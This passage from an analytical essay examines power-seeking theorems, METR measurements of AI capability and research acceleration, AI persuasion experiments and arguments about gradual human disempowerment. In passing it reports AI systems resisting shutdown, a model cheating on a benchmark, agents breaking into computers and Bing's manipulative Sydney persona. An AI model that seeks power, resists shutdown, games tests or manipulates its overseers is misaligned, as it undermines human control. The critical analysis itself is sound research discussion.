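The result is not true by definition. Power measures how well an agent could do on average, while the result concerns how often each action is best, so an action that leads to more power can still be the wrong one for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3, yet northeast is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The agent can still reach the resting places to the northeast after going north, but for most goals going north is a detour.

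### How the count depends on the description

The same arithmetic can favour shutdown. Suppose the designers in the illustration replace the shutdown state with nine harmless end states and keep the three behind "stay on". If all twelve get independent random rewards, 9/12 of reward functions favour one of the harmless states. The best reward among those nine averages 0.9, compared with 0.75 for staying on.

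Thorstad makes this objection with a region he calls Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state might stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, developers can remove the danger simply by telling their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they have given up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

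That reply is surely right, but it exposes the original result to the same objection. Giving the nine harmless states a single shared reward restores that result, with 3/4 of reward functions favouring staying on. Someone could then ask whether the three states behind "stay on" differ by the standard of the agent's goal. If they also share one reward, half of reward functions favour each choice. The number of options therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent's goal.

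A defender could say that the outside world contains more things an agent might care about than a sheep-counting program does. Developers want agents to write software, run laboratories and make money, and Dreamland would be useless to an agent with any of those goals. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what developers want from their agents, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

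### From staying switched on to disempowering people

Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about agents avoiding shutdown, while the fear is that agents will permanently disempower humanity. He argues that shutdown avoidance matters mainly as a reply to someone who says people could simply switch off a machine that was already trying to take over, and that it does not show a machine would try to take over in the first place.

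Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, suggesting that patient agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could, and would gather resources at other agents' expense. They call the claim about resources a conjecture. They also say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would tend to disempower others.

The gap is real because power in the formula is only the ability to reach one's own goals. An agent that wanted to save whales would have more power with a larger budget, even if nobody else lost anything. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent could even increase its power by shutting itself down, if it valued being shut down most.

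Thorstad also examines an earlier theorem that deals directly with taking resources from others. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided an imaginary universe into regions and considered an agent that could value each region differently. They proved that an agent that does not care about a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so helps the agent elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still strip it if the gain elsewhere is large enough, so humans would be in danger if they lived in a region the agent cared little about.

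Thorstad finds this true but unsurprising, and compares it with his own indifference to the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The weight on the human region comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they make it large, the same mathematics implies that the agent will move resources towards people. The theorem does show that a little concern for humans may not protect them, because gains elsewhere could outweigh it. It does not establish how much concern a real system would have.

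### What shuffled goals say about real ones

Even if a result holds for most reward functions, we may learn little from it about any actual agent. Thorstad illustrates this with an eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues' paper. It has a starting point, a shutdown state, and a three-state room on each side. He supposes that an agent values these states as follows.

| | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
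|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own values | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

The agent shuts down because it has the values in the top row. It has no reason to act on the shuffled versions, which are not its values. They support a warning only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, had its designers or training been slightly different.

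Thorstad thinks this is often false, and gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four acts, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice. That is 3/4, the same proportion as for staying on in the illustration with four end states. Yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad is likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random draw.

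Because of this objection, the vote can't be read as a forecast. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage a bad kind of power-seeking. On that more modest reading, the theorem gives designers a reason not to pick goals carelessly, but it can't be used to estimate how often careful designers fail.

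However, this example, like his bank example, assumes a person whose values turned out well. The philosopher's decency is no more evidence about what training will produce than a shuffled list of numbers would be.

### Which tendencies survive when desires are random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants the assumption that critics find hardest to accept, that an AI system's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks whether she would be more likely to choose some acts than others. If she has *n* acts to choose from, an act is convergent, in his weak sense, when her chance of choosing it is better than 1 in *n*.

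Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her mind or gather resources would only delay the delivery. People sometimes reply that these steps would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about desires that are supposed to be unknown.

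He still finds three biases. Sia would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He thinks the three biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

The bias towards later choices that Gallow describes overlaps with the results of Turner and colleagues. In the example with four end states, staying on is also the act that leaves Sia a later choice. The two can differ in other cases, because an agent may value having a choice without trying to make every option as safe as possible. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, adds that removing humans could also close off options, because the agent would then have fewer others to deal with.

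Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

### When an agent's options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea in a more general setting. He replaces the endless stream of rewards with a decision tree, made up of branching choices and chance events that end in one of a limited number of outcomes. A plan for moving through the tree fixes the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power at one point in the tree than at another if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries there.

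The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and picks the lottery with the highest average utility. Tarsney assumes very little about where these numbers come from: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. He proves different results for four meanings of "a larger set".

| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
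|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More likely than not to take it |
| The other position's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Almost certain to take it |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least as likely to take it as not |
| Room to improve in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | More likely than not to take it |

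Survival fits the top row if we treat a surviving agent that does nothing as equivalent to a destroyed one. Survival then seems to offer every option that destruction does, and more. This is more favourable to Bostrom than Gallow's verdict, but the assumption can fail. If an AI system fought off an attempt to switch it off and then sat idle, the world would not be as it would have been had the system accepted shutdown, because people would react to the fight. Tarsney says that real choices rarely fit the top two rows, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

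He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. His proof uses a choice between two positions, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

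An agent that gives a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth prefers the position that lets it rule out the bad outcome. That guarantees it a utility of 1, while the other position gives it an expected utility of only 5/6. An agent that gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the position that lets it raise the chance of that outcome, because it then has a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3. Neither position is simply more powerful, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

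The prediction gets stronger as an agent gets closer to being able to control everything. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In his model, an agent with absolute power could not do better, whatever it wanted, because it could choose its favourite outcome. Falling slightly short of absolute power changes the averages only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it might accept large sacrifices or risks, unless it already expected to do very well without it.

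If future AI agents instead live among many others and none can hope for anything close to absolute power, seeking power may carry great risks and close off other things they want. Tarsney thinks the theorems may then predict relatively little about how these agents will behave. How much the theorems predict therefore depends partly on how much more capable AI could become than everyone else.

An agent can also have Tarsney's kind of power without taking it from anyone else. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. But if a machine had near-absolute power over the world, people could shape their future only for as long as it chose to let them, whatever it wanted.

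### From ideal agents to trained networks

Trained AI systems resemble the agents in these theorems in some ways. Developers shape them by reward, and they too cannot finish a task once switched off. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal agents, because the field is trying to make learned behaviour closer to optimal.

The differences are large, however. A real system sees only part of its surroundings and seldom finds the best possible policy. An option it cannot find gives it no power in practice. Turner and colleagues note that a person could follow a policy of buying what turns out to be the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the person has the power to win. They therefore offer a second formula that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this formula, a position with fewer but easier options can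 give the agent more power.

In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, but a trained network may not pursue the reward it was trained on, or have any single stable goal. This problem remains with Tarsney's agents, because he too assumes that they consistently maximise one fixed set of utilities.

Goertzel's point that real goals will not be a random sample applies here too. Training might make power-seeking less likely than the theorems suggest if a model learns ordinary restraint from human writing, or more likely if developers reward persistence in long tasks. The theorems do not describe training, so they cannot establish which is the case.

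In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli tried to narrow the gap by dropping the assumption that agents are optimal. They considered many kinds of decision-making, including random choice and choices learned from experience. Their theory depends on whether changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. They speculated that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, in which case most settings of the reward would produce agents that tend to seek power.

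Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond the theorems and needs its own argument. That argument would have to come from evidence about training, such as which goals networks acquire under the rewards developers actually use. Experiments in which models have resisted shutdown are relevant to that question, but they neither confirm nor refute the theorems, because the theorems are about perfect agents, which the models are not.

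## Whether machines can outpace human thought, and whether that gives them power

Whether a machine could approach the absolute power in Tarsney's model depends on how far AI can surpass human thinking and whether better thinking brings power. Evidence on the first question grew quickly in 2026, but there is much less on the second.

### What physics allows

Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued in a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that no physical law stops particles from being organised to compute better than a human brain. The brain evolved to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and there is no reason to think these constraints produced the best possible computer.

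The argument assumes that intelligence is a kind of information processing, as Tegmark says in an interview summarised by MIT News. People who reject this because they think machines can't be conscious would still need to name a task that no machine could ever do.

Even so, the argument only shows that better thinking machines are possible. Physics also allows a bridge across the Atlantic.

Nick Bostrom compared the materials in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The first two rows below use his figures.

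| | Brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 300 million metres a second |
| Size | Limited by the skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Copying | Nobody knows how to copy what a brain has learned | Anyone with the file can copy a trained model |

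Signal speed limits how large a fast-thinking system can be. At 120 metres a second, a nerve signal takes just over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and light travels about 375 kilometres in that time.

Processors switch ten million times faster than neurons, but how much faster a computer thinks depends on the task, because each processor cycle does very little. A language model with 100 billion internal numbers needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one short piece of text, while a brain's tens of billions of neurons all work at once. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports that AI agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the software tasks they complete. The gap is much wider in conversation. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI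 out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems answered in under a second with replies averaging 294 words.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing organisation. Quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, in the way that people think better than dogs, which could not learn algebra even if their minds ran a million times faster.

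Today's systems already have some of the first two advantages, because they write quickly and their owners can run many copies. But the copies need computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, company researchers at the 90th percentile of usage were using $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand different experts. Quality is harder to judge, because most tests only cover problems whose answers people already know how to check.

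### Measuring machines in human hours

METR's best-known measurement is of which tasks machines can finish, rather than how they think. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and estimates how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

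In symbols, the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone.

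A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

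When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (November 2026) gave a doubling time of four months. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

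These results count against Yann LeCun's older argument that language models' errors must accumulate because a model that produces text piece by piece risks going wrong at every step. If each step had a 1% chance of ruining the work, a task of 100 steps would succeed 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps almost never. But agents can run their code, see that it fails and repair it, so an early mistake doesn't have to ruin the task. LeCun also argues that models trained mainly on text lack the understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. METR's tasks can't settle that, since an agent can do all of them at a computer.

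By spring 2026 the best models had reached the limit of METR's test. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the range is so wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR also could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert discusses as a case of cheating. If a model finds a way to pass without doing the task, its score is a poor measure of its ability.

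The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it matters less for the growth from 50 minutes to 16 hours, because Fithian found that above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take.

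The most serious limitation is that METR uses self-contained tasks with clear goals that a computer can check. The people METR times know no more about the background than a new employee would, so someone familiar with the project might finish much sooner. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

In November 2026, METR tried to address some of this by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation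 is that developers can easily reward a model for code that works, but struggle to reward it for choosing a good research direction, because it takes months to learn whether the choice was good.

OpenAI's records of its own research also suggest that the time horizons overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for tasks needing four to eight. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to its research.

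Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such records that the famous charts badly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. His claim about what AI can do is well supported. A model with a horizon of 16 hours should usually succeed at three-hour tasks, yet OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of them months after METR had measured such a horizon. Part of the gap may come from the method, since OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take while METR mostly timed people doing them. His claim about the rate of improvement depends partly on his standard of success. At 80% reliability, he finds much slower growth from June to October than the forecasts implied. But the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is also fast progress.

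### Machines that improve machines

All these trends could change if AI took over the work of improving AI. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the classic argument in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one than people could, and its successor could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

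Good's argument shows why improvement might continue, but not why it would speed up. Whether it does depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that doubling a system's ability also doubles the amount of research it can do in a month, and that the first doubling took 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, so in practice some physical limit would have to stop it. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows down even though machines are doing all the research.

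The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad doubts that their improvement would keep accelerating. He argues that good ideas usually get harder to find. For example, economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Any part of the process that does not speed up, such as running experiments or building chip factories, can also hold back the rest. On many tasks, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in performance.

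These are good reasons not to assume an explosion, but they do not rule one out, because the supply of machine researchers might grow faster than research gets harder. For a long time, this debate had little direct evidence. METR collected some between August and October 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing researchers.

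METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, then on the simplest reading AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

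The estimate depends on METR's method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

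The figure also includes models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise did not change. In documents published with two earlier models, Anthropic had estimated accelerations of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times.

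Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time, the whole would go only about 2.2 times as fast.

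Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves readers relying on the judgment of an organisation that needs Anthropic's permission to see the data. METR took no payment for the work, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have questioned its independence because it needs that permission.

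A doubled pace also does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, that work has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce still more capable AI. He became much more confident about the first stage because a moderate rise in capability had led to a large increase in research work.

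The next stage is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest version of this objection, that a shortage of computing power would cancel out the benefit of extra research work. He says some economists have held this view. The shortage could still start to matter later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, so progress might slow if developers could not keep making training runs bigger. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident in this conclusion.

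Davidson came to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but changed his view of whether an explosion would follow only moderately. That seems right, because METR found AI helping human researchers, who still ran the process. Good's argument is about what happens once machines no longer need humans for this work, and the data from 2026 contain no example of that.

### How a capable machine might become a powerful one

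METR's work at Anthropic also shows that fast progress is not always dangerous. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that existed in mid-July. METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

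Hawking and his co-authors imagined superior machines outsmarting financial markets, "out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons that people could not understand. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, as similarly expecting that any systems to emerge from a cycle of self-improvement could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower human civilisation.

Trading and building weapons both require more than thinking. Trading takes money and an account, and a weapon takes materials, equipment and someone or something to do the work. A system might design a weapon in an hour and still need months to test it. People much less intelligent than the machine could refuse to supply what it needed.

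The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. After a method is invented, firms have to build products from it, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and an intelligent system has that ability only if it gets the means to act. They therefore want safety efforts to concentrate on limiting AI's access to those means and on making society better able to withstand accidents and attacks. They also point out that people can extend their own abilities with tools, including AI.

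This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence automatically brings power. It also fits the evidence that agents do much better on tidy tests than in real work. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the agents' failures on METR's open-ended tasks.

But even if the economy as a whole adopts AI slowly, the few places that matter most for this argument can adopt it very fast. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI rose by 62% between September and October 2026. The researchers said that keeping their coding agents for three months was worth giving up 30% of their team's computing power. Institutions also don't always control how much access AI has. People may grant it one decision at a time, and AI agents have already broken into computers without permission.

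Persuasion is a direct test of the objection, because a system that can persuade people can get them to supply the money, access or physical work it lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Hackenburg and colleagues registered their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them which one they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

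The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people in the study. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited ordinary people, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The AI systems came from several companies, and the researchers told them to persuade by giving information.

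| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with an unrelated chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In another experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and trained against the AI that had beaten them. They could read their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers slowed its replies to about 92 seconds and kept its messages to about the length of a debater's, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared.

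AI won these contests, even against world champions, mainly by making more factual claims in each conversation. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like an advantage of speed more than quality.

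In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results make the claim that AI can only match ordinary people at persuasion out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were no more persuasive than the average person and could not match professional debaters. The results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing an opinion about policy is not acting against one's own interests, and giving up a few pence of a bonus is a very small sacrifice.

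The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments answered, usually about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation may still be enough to get a password or a signature that day. Lasting influence might need many conversations, and nobody has tested whether their effects would add up.

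The participants were also paid to read and reply to a stranger. People outside a study can leave the conversation, and they may trust a friend or their doctor more than a stream of facts from a stranger. They can also ask another AI for the other side of the argument. The human persuaders in these experiments had no AI help during the conversation.

The AI systems argued for positions the researchers had given them. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such systems to increase the influence of people who can afford the best ones, or of the companies that decide what their models will argue for. They also mention that a system with misaligned goals could try to influence the people who check it. Those people, unlike the participants in these experiments, would know they were dealing with an AI and would have reason to distrust it.

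## The argument that people could hand over control step by step

People might also give up control without any persuasion from AI systems. On this passive route, they would hand over one piece of work after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply.

### Losing control by being worse at the work

Katja Grace, the main author of AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), reduces the reasoning to five steps. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

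1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore hand most decisions to AI systems wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems can also take decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are good enough to manipulate the situation.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

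The argument does not depend on superintelligence, because "better" can mean faster or cheaper as well as wiser. A mediocre system at a hundredth of the price could take over many decisions.

The third step brings back something close to power-seeking. The argument can drop that step, but then the fourth has to follow from the second, which it doesn't do directly. A passenger in a self-driving car has given up thousands of decisions about steering and braking but still chooses where to go. Control depends on who makes the few decisions that determine the rest, and on whether the passenger can get out. The fifth step also needs support. People alive today will not control the next century either, but that worries them less because other people will control it. To show that the future would be bad, Grace's argument needs a reason to think that whatever controls it will give little weight to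 human interests.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to guide him. He must hire someone to run the company and much of his life. The fortune attracts many applicants, and he has to choose among them through interviews and trial periods. An applicant who cares about him and one who only knows how to seem reasonable may look the same to a child. Developers who reward an AI system for behaviour that looks good to them could have the same trouble. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses the analogy to illustrate another worry, that methods that work on today's systems may fail on far more capable ones.

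The child is worse off than we are in some ways. He has no allies, while people have courts and auditors, can use one AI system to check another, and build the systems they would be putting in charge. But he will grow up, and in ten years he may understand the business well enough to sack a bad manager, whereas people who had handed their affairs to improving machines would understand less of those affairs each year.

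### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* on institutions, which Grace's steps leave out. They attribute how well governments, markets and cultures serve people partly to deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but they think it may matter more that these institutions cannot run without people. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an idea needs someone to repeat it. An institution that ruins the people it depends on therefore damages itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society has had it.

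In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. People therefore matter to the economy both as buyers and as workers. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain from supplying it, and the customer has money to spend because somebody pays for the customer's work.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI, by contrast, could compete with people across nearly all mental work. Wages would then stop being people's main source of income, and with less money, people would have less say in what firms produce.

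Firms would have strong reasons to hand over control to AI. A firm that waits for human approval would be slower than rivals that don't. A firm can copy an AI system in minutes, while a new expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. A student who expects AI to read medical scans has little reason to spend a decade learning to do it. Skilled people could therefore become scarce before the machines are ready to replace them, which would make the handover harder to reverse.

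Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary reasoning to culture. Ideas compete to spread, and some harmful ones spread widely, but until now every idea has needed human hosts. An ideology that destroys its community tends to disappear with it, which has roughly limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

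Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers covered it, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. The case is also weaker than they suggest, because it was people, fascinated by Sydney, who made it famous.

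Kulveit and colleagues base their account of the state on the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more inclusive. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a willing army has reason to build schools and extend the vote. In South Korea and Taiwan, they write, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. An automated security force might never refuse, and it could watch enough of the population to stop a protest before it began.

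Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment is much harder to reach. If people own the businesses, the demand for land and energy comes from those owners, so some people would still hold power, though it would be terribly concentrated. For humanity as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to control resources on their own account, or firms would have to go on producing for one another without ultimately supplying any person. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both possibilities, but their evidence on labour and taxes is not relevant to either.

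### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

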